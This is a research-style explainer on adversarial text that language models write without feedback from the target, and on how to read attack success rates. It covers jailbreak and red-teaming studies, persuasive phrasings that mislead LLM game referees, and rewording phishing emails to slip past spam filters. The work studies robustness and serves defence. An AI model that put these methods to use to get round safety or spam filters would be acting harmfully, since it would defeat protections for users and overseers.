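# Adversarial text written by language models without feedback from the target, and what it shows about robustness

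## What it means to generate attacks without feedback

Adversarial text is text written to make a language system give a wrong or unwanted output. The system might be a spam filter, a chatbot, or a model that grades other models' answers. Its robustness is the degree to which its outputs stay correct when it receives such text. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the system, often with text written by a large language model. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes every attack in advance and receives no information about the system's responses.

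The tabletop role-playing game *Call of Cthulhu* gives a harmless example. Players describe what their characters do, and a referee decides whether the action simply succeeds or, if it is risky, needs a dice roll. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as referees. In one scene, a character on the rain-slick roof of a magistrate's compound wants to reach a teahouse balcony across a wide gap above a rocky courtyard. One version of the player's statement says plainly that the character takes a run and tries to jump. In another, the player claims to be an imperial scout who is used to rooftop chases. A third uses bad physics to argue that wet tiles push a jumper farther, and a fourth just announces a successful leap. The danger is the same in every version, so the referee should always ask for a roll. If it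 asks for one after the plain statement but grants success after the bad physics, the wording has caused the error.

The referee in this example is the target, the model or system under test. The language model that writes the players' statements is the generator. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Here, the judge is a rule that compares the referee's answer with the ruling that experienced human referees agreed on. Feedback is any information about the target's response to one attack that the generator receives before writing another. Single-pass generation means writing each attack once, from instructions alone, with no feedback. In an iterative attack, the generator revises its text after the target responds.

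### The protocol, step by step

A researcher starts by choosing which failures the attacks should cause. Chen and colleagues crossed sixteen skills, such as jumping, picking locks and first aid, with four settings that range from a 1920s city to ancient China. Each combination got six risky scenes, and each scene got the four phrasings described above, for a total of 1,536 statements. They added 256 statements about routine actions that need no roll, so that a referee couldn't score perfectly by demanding a roll for everything.

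The generator is also given instructions that describe the task, the style of attack and the limits on content. The game study's template calls for scenes with real risk and then for the four phrasings of each. It contains nothing about which model will referee or how any referee has ruled before. Instructions can also be very short. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Their basic prompt was a single line that opened a numbered list of questions to ask someone.

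The generator then produces one text per goal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run would give different texts, but a strict single-pass design keeps the output of the first. One run can produce several texts. With the game template, the generator writes 24 statements in a single run, so the later statements can be influenced by the earlier ones. This is still not feedback, because no referee has read the earlier statements.

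Filtering removes texts that are unfit for the test. Perez and colleagues kept only outputs that contained a question mark. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, had a language model alter sentences so that a classifier would mislabel them, then automatically checked how many words had changed and how close the new meaning was to the old. If a text failed the check, their program restored the original sentence, and the attempt counted as a failure. Chen and colleagues used human reviewers. One experienced referee and one long-time player reviewed the statements, a second referee independently reviewed all of them, and a third checked a random tenth. The reviewers also rewrote some statements that were too close to the plain version. Such corrections depend only on the text, whereas dropping statements because the target had resisted them would use feedback from the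 target.

The researcher now sends the surviving texts to the target under fixed conditions. All 22 referees in the game study received the same instructions and ran on their providers' default settings. Each returned a yes or no on the roll, the name of the relevant skill, and a reason of at most thirty words.

Judging replies is easy when a correct answer exists, but harder otherwise. Offensiveness is a matter of degree, so Perez and colleagues trained a smaller language model to classify the chatbot's replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview of such testing, describes two other methods. One matches replies against a list of keywords, which is easy to control but ignores meaning. The other asks another language model for a verdict. The judge's mistakes affect the result, so a judge with many false negatives will make a weak target look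 strong.

The last step is to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that the judge marks as successful. The rate means little unless the researcher says which of the two it measures and how many tries each goal received. It also matters how the researcher handles errors the model makes without an attack. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of altered names, tokens and rewrites, computes its rates only over items that the model gets right unaltered, so that existing errors are not counted as successful attacks. Chen and colleagues instead report failures on the plain phrasing alongside failures on the persuasive ones.

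### Grades of feedback

Attackers differ in how much they learn about the target. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to sort attacks on text classifiers into four classes: blind, decision-based, score-based and gradient-based. Chatbots have added another level of feedback, since they return whole paragraphs, whereas a classifier returns a label.

The lowest level is the blind class, in which the attacker gets no feedback. Single-pass generation belongs there. At the next level, the attacker learns only whether an attempt worked. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built an attack of this kind, Static Deceptor, in *From Insight to Exploit*. After each attempt, the generator learns whether the text fooled the target and whether it stayed close enough to the original meaning, and it may try again for up to eight rounds. Such feedback does not show whether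 a failed attempt came close to working.

The target's full reply can show why an attack failed. A refusal may include a reason, and a partial answer shows which part of a request went through. Purpura and colleagues describe the usual loop: the generator submits an attack, a judge evaluates the exchange, and the generator receives the verdict before trying again. When the target returns only a label, an attacker can try to reconstruct the missing explanation. The second attack by Sultana and colleagues, Dynamic Deceptor, asks a separate language model why the target probably decided as it did, and another model turns that explanation into new instructions for the generator. With GPT-4o, the extra reasoning raised the average cost per input from $0.015 to $0.070.

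Numerical scores are even more useful for a search. Suppose a spam filter rates a message as 90% likely to be spam, then 60% after an edit. The filter still labels the message as spam, but the attacker knows that the edit helped and can build on it. In the threat model of *Antares-Smaug*, the stronger attacker tries many strings on each item, reads the output probabilities and keeps the best string.

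An attacker with internal access has the target's architecture and parameters and can calculate which small change to the input would most increase the error. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this a white-box attack, the standard name, and calls attacks without such access black-box. Black-box attacks can therefore differ widely in how much feedback they use. The term covers both an attack that queries the target four thousand times, reading a score after every query, and an attack that never queries it.

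### Feedback that arrives through the researcher

Knowledge of the target can shape the attacks even if the generator never receives a reply, for example through the generator's prompt. A researcher might try a batch of attacks, find that few succeed, and rewrite the prompt before trying again. The generator writes each text in the final batch in a single pass, but the prompt reflects the results of earlier batches. Perez and colleagues report that finding a prompt for a new behaviour usually took a few minutes of reading samples and adjusting the wording. This introduces no feedback from the target if the researcher reads only the generator's questions. If the researcher also reads the chatbot's answers and picks the prompt that drew the worst ones, the prompt is fitted to that chatbot. Readers can't tell from the finished attacks which of the two happened, so they depend on the description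 of how the prompt was developed.

Selection is the other route, and work by Xu and colleagues shows that it can have a large effect. They wrote nine instructions for altering a sentence by changing its characters, its words or the whole sentence. Against GPT-3.5, the best single instruction succeeded on about 15% of sentences, averaged over the tasks, or about 17% when the prompt also contained worked examples. They then ran all nine on each sentence and kept whichever result fooled the model. This raised the averages to 42.54% and 48.34%, nearly three times those of the best single instruction, without the generator learning anything between attempts.

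These higher figures are a fair measure of nine tries per sentence, but they would badly overstate how often a single try succeeds. If somebody stored only the successful texts and replayed them against the same GPT-3.5, the success rate would be close to 100%, because the earlier test had already filtered out the failures.

### Terms that are easy to confuse with single-pass generation

Many papers call single-pass generation "one-shot", which invites confusion with several neighbouring ideas.

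A single-turn attack consists of one message to the target, however that message was produced. An attacker could revise a message fifty times, trying each version in a new conversation, and the successful version would still be single-turn from the target's side. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Purpura and colleagues classify iterative attacks as multi-turn, although they describe these attacks as tracking earlier attempts on the same starting text, without needing a long conversation with the target.

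A "zero-shot" prompt contains no worked examples, and a "few-shot" prompt contains a few. Whether a few-shot attack is blind depends on where its examples come from. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, compares a fixed prompt template without examples to prompts that contain one to five pairs of machine-written and human-written passages. The pairs show the generator what human writing looks like but contain no feedback from the detector. Similarly, the five examples in the few-shot prompts of Xu and colleagues only illustrate the kind of edit. The few-shot method of Perez and colleagues, however, drew its examples from an earlier batch of questions and favoured those that had already produced offensive replies, so the examples themselves were feedback.

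Repeated sampling means generating several independent single-pass attacks for the same goal and counting a success if any one of them works. Unlike an iterative attack, it does not use the result of one attempt to improve the next. But someone must still test each attempt on the target, which an attacker with only one chance to send a message cannot do.

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made or selected against. The first model is often a surrogate, a stand-in for the target that the attacker can query or train. Gu and colleagues measure transfer by counting how many of the examples that fool the first model also fool the second. Single-pass attacks have no such first model unless someone has selected them on a surrogate. An attack made with many rounds of feedback from one model can also be used on another without any feedback from the new target.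 Sultana and colleagues did this by storing the texts that their iterative attacks had produced and running them unchanged on other classifiers.

An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular target or defence being tested. Attackers often adapt by iterating, but someone who studies a defence and then writes a single text to defeat it has also made an adaptive attack.

### Why researchers use it

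The plainest reason to generate attacks without feedback is to save money and compute. Human testers are expensive, and Purpura and colleagues note that this limits the number and variety of the attacks they write. A single-pass generator also takes less compute than an iterative one, because it writes its attacks once, before any target is run. In the game study, each run of a template produces 24 risky or 8 routine statements, so 96 runs produce one generator's 1,792 statements. Three generators supplied 5,376 statements, and the 22 referees gave about 118,000 rulings on them, whereas an iterative attack would have had to start over for each referee.

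This also produces a fixed attack set, which researchers can store and replay unchanged against each target. Others can rerun the test later, and because every target faces the same texts, a difference between two scores cannot come from one target having received harder attacks. It can with an iterative attack, which writes different texts for each target. But fixed sets become outdated. Xu and colleagues objected to testing GPT-3.5 with AdvGLUE, a well-known collection of adversarial sentences. It was built against much older models, and they doubted that it could measure a newer model's robustness.

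Some real attackers, like the blind generator, get no feedback from the target. A spammer may be unable to test a message on the recipient's filter, and a service may block an account that sends thousands of near-identical queries. Zang and colleagues raised this objection to the score-based attacks of their time, one of which needed more than 2,000 queries on average to produce a single adversarial text. They also called the success rates of blind attacks mostly unsatisfactory. A blind test is realistic only for attackers who cannot query the target, and a low success rate in such a test is not direct evidence about attackers who can. Chen and colleagues therefore make no claim about optimised or adaptive adversaries.

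### How the method developed

Early black-box attacks on text classifiers relied heavily on feedback. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) replaced words with near-synonyms and used a genetic algorithm to search for good combinations. The algorithm kept 60 altered versions of a text, scored each by the target's confidence, and recombined the best for up to 20 rounds. It succeeded on 97% of film reviews in a sentiment task and on 70% of items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to see how far the target's confidence falls, then swaps the most influential words for synonyms until the decision changes. On their classification tasks, it needed between 123 queries per text for short film reviews and 4,403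 for long news articles.

Methods that generate attacks without feedback developed alongside those that use it. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a given grammatical pattern. They produced paraphrases from ten patterns per sentence, which would now be called repeated sampling, and discarded those that had drifted too far from the original. They counted an example as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. The method broke 41.8% of examples in a sentiment task, although the network received no signal from the classifier. The researchers suggested adding such a signal in future work. Four years later, Perez and colleagues used large language models as both attacker and target. Their generator wrote half a million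 questions without feedback, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They then used the successful questions as examples in the prompt and as training data, and finally rewarded success through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The strongest version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its questions were less varied, and 78% of them contained the same word.

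In 2023 Xu and colleagues applied language models to the older task of altering a given sentence. Sultana and colleagues later found that their method, PromptAttack, had almost no effect on newer models. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) reintroduced feedback from the target in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They asked three openly available language models to alter 643 posts that a hate-speech classifier had flagged. Before each update, the generator received its previous versions and the classifier's scores, and it could make up to 50 updates. Successful attacks needed about four to seven updates on average. The success rate ranged from 45% to 97%, depending on the generator and on whether the researchers limited the size of each edit. OpenChat 3.5 produced both extremes, with 97% without a limit and 45% with one. Without a limit, it could rewrite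 whole sentences and sometimes reversed the meaning of a post, in which case the classifier was right not to flag the new version.

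## What a success rate from single-pass attacks estimates

Perez and colleagues reported a success rate of 3.7%, which is the share of single texts that worked. Iyyer and colleagues reported 41.8%, the share of examples on which at least one of several texts worked. Alzantot and colleagues reported 97%, but for a search guided by the target's scores. To judge a target's robustness from such a figure, a reader has to know which kind of rate it is and how far it could be from the other two.

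### Three quantities

Let x be a goal, such as getting the game referee to grant the rooftop jump without a dice roll. For each goal, the rules of the test allow a set of texts, A(x), and might exclude texts over a certain length or edits that change a sentence's meaning. The generator picks a text a from this set at random, but picks some texts far more often than others. Suppose for now that the target always gives the same reply to the same text and that the judge makes no mistakes. Then s(a, x) is 1 if the text works and 0 if it fails.

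Write p(x) for the probability that one text from the generator works on goal x. The single-draw rate is the average of this probability over the goals:

R(1) = average over x of p(x)

The K-draw rate is the success rate of repeated sampling with K texts for each goal:

R(K) = average over x of the probability that at least one of K texts works

The best-attack rate belongs to an ideal adaptive attacker, who can pick the most effective allowed text for every goal:

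R(best) = average over x of the largest s(a, x) among all texts a in A(x)

Because s is either 1 or 0, the best-attack rate is simply the share of goals for which a working text exists at all.

These rates always satisfy R(1) ≤ R(K) ≤ R(best). Extra draws can only add chances to succeed, so the K-draw rate is at least as high as the single-draw rate. If any of the K texts works, the allowed set contains a working text and the ideal attacker would have chosen one, so R(best) is at least as high as R(K). Both inequalities hold for each goal, so they also hold for the averages.

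The order depends on both attackers choosing from the same set of texts. In the tests by Struppek and colleagues, OpenChat 3.5 succeeded less than half as often once they limited the size of its edits, although it still received feedback. A single-pass generator without that limit could easily beat an iterative one with it. Randomness in the target can also reverse the order if one attacker sends more messages than the other. If every text works one time in ten, the best single message succeeds 10% of the time, while at least one of twenty messages from an ordinary generator succeeds about 88% of the time. The order holds again if the ideal attacker may also send twenty messages, since it could send the same ones as the generator.

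No experiment measures the best-attack rate directly, because nobody can try every allowed text. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about image classifiers. It defines adversarial risk as the expected loss on the worst permitted version of each input, and notes that any actual attacker gives only a lower bound on it. It calls the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity", meaning that the model has weaknesses the attacker fails to find. One defended classifier kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but fell to 0% under the attack in this paper.

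Success rates measured with iterative attacks on text are also lower bounds on R(best), and a poor iterative attack can succeed less often than a good single-pass one.

Some researchers aim for a level of robustness between the average and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand most changes to an input rather than all. The single-draw rate is closer to that aim than to a worst-case guarantee, but for this rate "most" means most of what one particular generator writes.

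Testing more goals doesn't close the gap between R(1) and R(best). If a generator succeeds on 10 of 100 randomly chosen goals, its single-draw rate, R(1), could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Testing thousands of goals would narrow that range, but the result would still be an estimate of R(1). Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, calls the success rate a consistent estimator of vulnerability with respect to a fixed family of attacks. Such an estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows, and here the true value depends on which attacks the researcher chose.

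### From one draw to many

For a single goal, the effect of extra draws follows from a short calculation. One text fails with probability 1 − p. If the K texts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a text that works 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance of working.

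A test covers many goals, and it is tempting to put their average success rate into the formula in place of p. That is wrong unless every goal is equally easy. The correct procedure applies the formula to each goal first and then averages the results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write this as an integral over the distribution of p. If f(p) describes how common each value of p is among the goals, then

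R(K) = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^K f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Two targets can both fail on 10% of single attempts but differ widely under repeated attempts. Suppose the first fails 10% of the time on every goal, while the second always fails on the same tenth of the goals and never on the rest. After 20 attempts per goal, the first has failed at least once on about 88% of goals (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88), and the second on only 10%. The table also includes an intermediate target, which fails 20% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half.

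| Where the target is weak | 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every goal | 10% | 41% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 20% chance on half of the goals | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% |
| Certain failure on a tenth of the goals | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. Because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K flattens as p grows, the K-draw rate for a given average p is highest when every goal has the same success probability and lowest when each goal's probability is either 0 or 1. If a paper reports only a single-draw rate of 10%, the rate after 20 independent draws could be anywhere from 10% to 88%. To narrow this range, researchers need several draws per goal and a count of successes for each.

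Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a real case where average success rates were similar but success was distributed differently across requests. They sent 100 harmful requests, unaltered, to the chat model Llama 2 13B and collected 49 replies to each request under each of many settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. The single-draw rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the randomness. Many requests had become less likely to succeed on any one try, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one. These changes cancelled out in the average, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

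In that experiment the randomness came from the target's replies, not from a generator. The arithmetic is the same if p is the probability that a whole attempt succeeds, where an attempt consists of the text, the reply and the verdict. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt this way.

Published rates sometimes allow a rough check on how evenly a weakness is spread across goals. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran an attack on 100 goals with three different prompt templates for the generator. The attack normally revises its text over several rounds, but they also report results after one round, before any revision. Against the small open model Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals after that one round,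 and at least one template succeeded on 48%. If every goal had been equally easy and the attempts independent, the combined rate would have been about 49%, so the weakness seems to have been spread widely across the goals.

The same researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B against 36 versions of an attack that encodes its requests. The average version succeeded on 2.7% of goals and the best on 17%, while at least one version succeeded on 43%. If successes had been spread evenly across goals, that combined rate would have been at least 62%, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others. The best version overall was not the best for every goal, so a defender who blocked only that version would have left many of the vulnerable goals exposed.

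All of this assumes independent draws. Chen and colleagues' template has the generator write 24 statements in one run, so they may share a style or an idea. Suppose each run settles on one idea, and one idea in ten works. All 24 statements then succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is 10%, while the formula gives 92%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that results for correlated variants of a prompt can differ from the formula, and recommends reporting how varied the attempts were.

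### Estimating the rate for many draws

Testing a thousand draws per goal takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why this is hard. For any one goal with a nonzero p, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Yet in earlier experiments with repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, the average success rate over goals approached 100% much more slowly for most models, following a power law. This happens because attacks succeed on the easy goals early. After many attempts, the remaining goals have very small values of p, and their number determines how fast the average can still rise.

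A small test often records no success on those goals. If p is one in a thousand, a hundred draws will most likely produce none, just as they would if p were zero. Feng and colleagues examined the obvious method, which uses each goal's observed success rate as p and applies 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a goal had no success in the small test, its estimate is zero for any number of draws, so the method's predictions are too low.

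If a test includes at least k draws per goal, a researcher can estimate the success rate for k draws by counting what fraction of the possible sets of k texts include a success. Suppose that one of 20 texts worked on a goal, and the researcher wants the success rate for five draws. A quarter of the possible sets of five include the successful text, so the estimate is 25%. Treating the observed 5% as each draw's chance of success gives 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Counting is unbiased, but it cannot estimate the success rate for more draws than the test contained.

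To go further, Feng and colleagues assume a shape for the distribution of p. They use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large K, the formula becomes

R(K) ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The parameter α describes how many goals have p close to zero. With α = 0.4, for instance, ten times as many draws reduce the share of surviving goals to about 40% of what it was. If 30% of goals have survived 100 draws, about 12% should survive 1,000.

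The researchers fitted the curve to 100 attempts per goal and compared its predictions with the results of 1,000 attempts, for three attacks, two targets and two judges. The curve's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, while the curve predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

The prediction still depends on the assumption that p follows a Beta distribution. That distribution has no group of goals with p exactly zero, so the fitted rate always approaches 100% as K grows. The assumption would fail if the target were immune to the generator on a third of the goals, and a hundred draws might not reveal this. The fit also applies to only one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals. It predicts the results of more draws from the same generator but gives no information about the best-attack rate.

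### What successes and failures prove

One valid success proves that a weakness exists, no matter how the generator found the text, how many attempts failed before it, or how good the generator is. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as an "existence proof", to find examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. A success is valid only if the judge was right about the reply and the text was a fair test item.

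Failures are much weaker evidence. Suppose that n independent draws produce no success. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but small n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The method is standard in medicine, where a small trial may find no cases of a feared side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for that situation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless.

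If 300 draws all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%. At that rate, another 300 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The same holds for any number of draws, because the bound is defined as the rate at which that many draws would produce at least one success 95% of the time. A test with no successes therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can make as many attempts as the tester did.

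What the bound applies to also depends on how the draws are divided among goals. If all 300 aimed at the same goal, the bound applies to that goal. If each aimed at a different, randomly chosen goal, it applies to the single-draw rate averaged over goals, and the target could still be very weak on individual goals. A test with ten texts for each of 30 goals contains 300 attempts but only 30 independent choices of goal. If the target always fails on some goals and never on others, the extra nine texts per goal add no information, and the bound on the average is about 10% rather than 1%.

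Requests that all fail when tried once may often succeed when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, unaltered and once each, and none succeeded according to any of their three judges. They then requested 100 replies to each. According to the judge that scored how specific and convincing the replies were, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once. One researcher who read replies informally put the figure at about 42%. The single-try and 100-try results are compatible. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success on each try, about half would succeed within 100 tries, yet 50 single tries would all fail about 70% of the time. The 50 failures put an upper bound of 6% on the single-try success rate, so they don't rule out a rate of 0.7%. A judge's occasional false positives also add up over 100 tries, which is one reason a simple keyword check put the rate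 at 100%.

However many attacks fail, they don't bound the success rate of texts that the generator would never write. A generator might always write polite English prose because of its training or instructions. A million failed attacks would then show that its polite English prose rarely works. Poems could still succeed every time, and the test wouldn't detect it. Calculations of sampling error don't cover texts that had no chance of being sampled.

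### When two rates can be compared

Researchers usually report a success rate to argue that one target is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

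They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard drug are alive after three, doctors can conclude little about which drug is better. A larger trial would not help, because the two percentages would still refer to different periods. To avoid the same mistake with attacks, the researchers ask for a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the distribution of goals, and what the attacker may do and know. They also ask for a clear account of how the attempts for each goal combine into one result.

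Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The first, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the target's internal calculations to optimise a string over 500 steps. Its success rate was 31%, based on one reply per request to the string from the last step. The second, Generation Exploitation, samples replies under many different settings. Its success rate was 89%, but its developers collected 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the most promising one. They concluded that their attack was more effective. However, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the first attack 392 tries, by using strings from earlier steps.

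Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much an attack adds beyond the extra tries. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which had given each method about 50 tries per request but had tested the unaltered requests only once. They sent the unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each, with the randomness set high. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate, because the judges differed, and many of the requests were arguably harmless. Even so, much of the apparent effect of clever wording could have come from repetition.

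The same doubt applies to the three templates of Maple and colleagues. They conclude that the templates complement each other, since at least one template succeeded on 48% of goals and the best template alone succeeded on only 24%. But the combined figure comes from three attempts per goal instead of one. Running the best template three times per goal would separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra attempts. If that reached 45%, the variety of templates would have added very little.

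Unequal numbers of tries can also change which attack appears stronger. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues gave a fixed story template one try per goal and an iterative rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the template. When they limited both attacks to five tries, the template's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found that the ranking can also change when both attacks get the same number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than a trained attack generator on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

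Rates with the same name can also have different denominators. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed successes by attempts, and several attempts may share one goal. Its 3.00% rate for single-pass persuasion against Opus 4.8 is therefore not the share of goals achieved. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the rates for one attempt, many attempts and long conversations as separate quantities that should not be joined into one curve. It also recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can pick the number that gives the most flattering rate.

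Success rates on different topics are hard to compare, even when the target and the number of tries are the same. If 30% of attacks about fraud succeed and 10% of attacks about hate speech do, the target may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud requests may have been easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The difference would be meaningful if both sets of requests reflected what real users send, because it would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in practice.

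### Whether single-pass rates rank targets correctly

A more modest claim for single-pass testing is that its success rates, though too low, still rank targets correctly. If every target faces the same texts, the one that fails least often should also be the hardest to break with a stronger attack. Many benchmarks rely on a similar assumption when they rank models by a single score.

The ranking of two targets by single-pass success rate can reverse even when the stronger attack is just the same generator with more tries. Suppose that one target always fails on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of failing on each draw for every goal. After one draw per goal, the attack success rate is 20% against the first target and 10% against the second. After three draws the rates are 20% and 27%, and after 20 draws they are 20% and 88%. More draws cannot reverse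 the ranking if, for every probability p, the weaker target has at least as many goals with a chance of failure per draw above p as the other target has. Researchers can check this only if they have several draws per goal.

How targets rank against the best possible attack depends on weaknesses that the generator missed. Each target's best-attack success rate equals its single-draw rate plus a gap. If the success rate in the single-pass test is 30 points lower on target A than on target B, A is more robust to the best attack only if its gap is less than 30 points larger than B's. The test is guaranteed to order the two correctly if every allowed text that works on A also works on B, or if the gaps are equal. But it measures neither the gaps nor the overlap, so other evidence is needed to show that either condition holds.

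Two imaginary game referees show how the order can reverse. Both judge the same ten risky scenes, and the generator writes only prose. Referee A wrongly grants success in one scene when the player's statement is persuasive prose, but in all ten when it is verse. Referee B makes this mistake in only the same four scenes, whatever the style.

| Attack | Referee A | Referee B |
|---|---|---|
| One prose statement per scene | 10% | 40% |
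| Twenty prose statements per scene | 10% | 40% |
| Best statement for each scene, verse allowed | 100% | 40% |

An attacker who discovers verse can break Referee A every time. The single-pass test doesn't reveal this weakness because the generator never wrote verse, though the rules allowed it. Referee A therefore looks four times as robust in that test, and repeating the test twenty times seems to confirm the result.

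The evidence from real models is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of their three targets, attacks had the highest overall success rate against Vicuna-7B under every judge. They report changes in the ranking of attacks, but not of targets.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 published attacks, ran them on ten models with the same goals and the same judge, and found that the ranking of some models depended on the type of attack. Attacks that sample several candidates and keep the best succeeded 50.9% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 45.0% against GPT-4, so the newer model looked slightly weaker. Attacks that revise their text after seeing the target's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 71.5% against GPT-4. The two groups contain different attacks, with different ideas and numbers of tries, so the reversal can't be attributed to feedback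 alone. But a ranking of the two models based only on the sampling attacks would have been badly wrong for the attacks that use feedback.

The gap also appears to vary between targets. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, single-pass persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the rate for a full tree search, which explores many revisions of an attack. The study singles out Fable 5.1 for this small difference, and the strongest attack varied by target.

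A ranking by single-draw rate is most doubtful when one of the targets has been trained on texts from the same generator or a similar one. Such training can sharply lower the target's single-draw rate without making the texts that the generator never writes any less effective. The target then rises in the ranking while its best-attack rate stays the same. For targets of similar design that haven't had this training, it is more reasonable to assume that the gap between the two rates is the same for each target. Researchers can test this assumption by running a stronger attack on a few targets to see whether the order holds.

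## Attacks on text classifiers made without querying the target

Text classifiers are convenient targets for research because test items usually come with a correct label, which makes attacks easy to judge. Attackers who can't query the classifier may instead give a language model general instructions, practise on a surrogate classifier, or use a generator trained on attacks that worked against other models.

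### Instructions alone

Phishing emails are easy to test this way because a language model can reword an email without changing its request. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) compared how well filters detected original phishing emails and reworded versions. In a test with 1,200 messages, Gmail's spam filter missed 11 of the original phishing emails. It missed 41 after a language model given only instructions had reworded them, and 117 when the prompt also contained worked examples. The filter still caught more than 80% of the emails in the hardest version. Results like these also depend on how the texts were made. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten phishing detectors on texts from several generation methods and called for defences to be evaluated across different generators and methods.

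Single-pass rewriting can do more damage to fake-news detectors. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which labelled articles as real or fake without special training. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the articles without any information about the detectors, making fake ones imitate reputable newspapers and real ones imitate tabloids. Across three collections of articles, the models' average accuracy on the rewritten versions was 56% to 69% of its original value. The models therefore mislabelled at least 31% to 44% of the articles they had first labelled correctly, and more if the rewriting also turned some earlier mistakes into correct answers.

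The most damaging set of rewrites lowered every model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, while their confidence scores stayed high. On one collection, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 37.1%.

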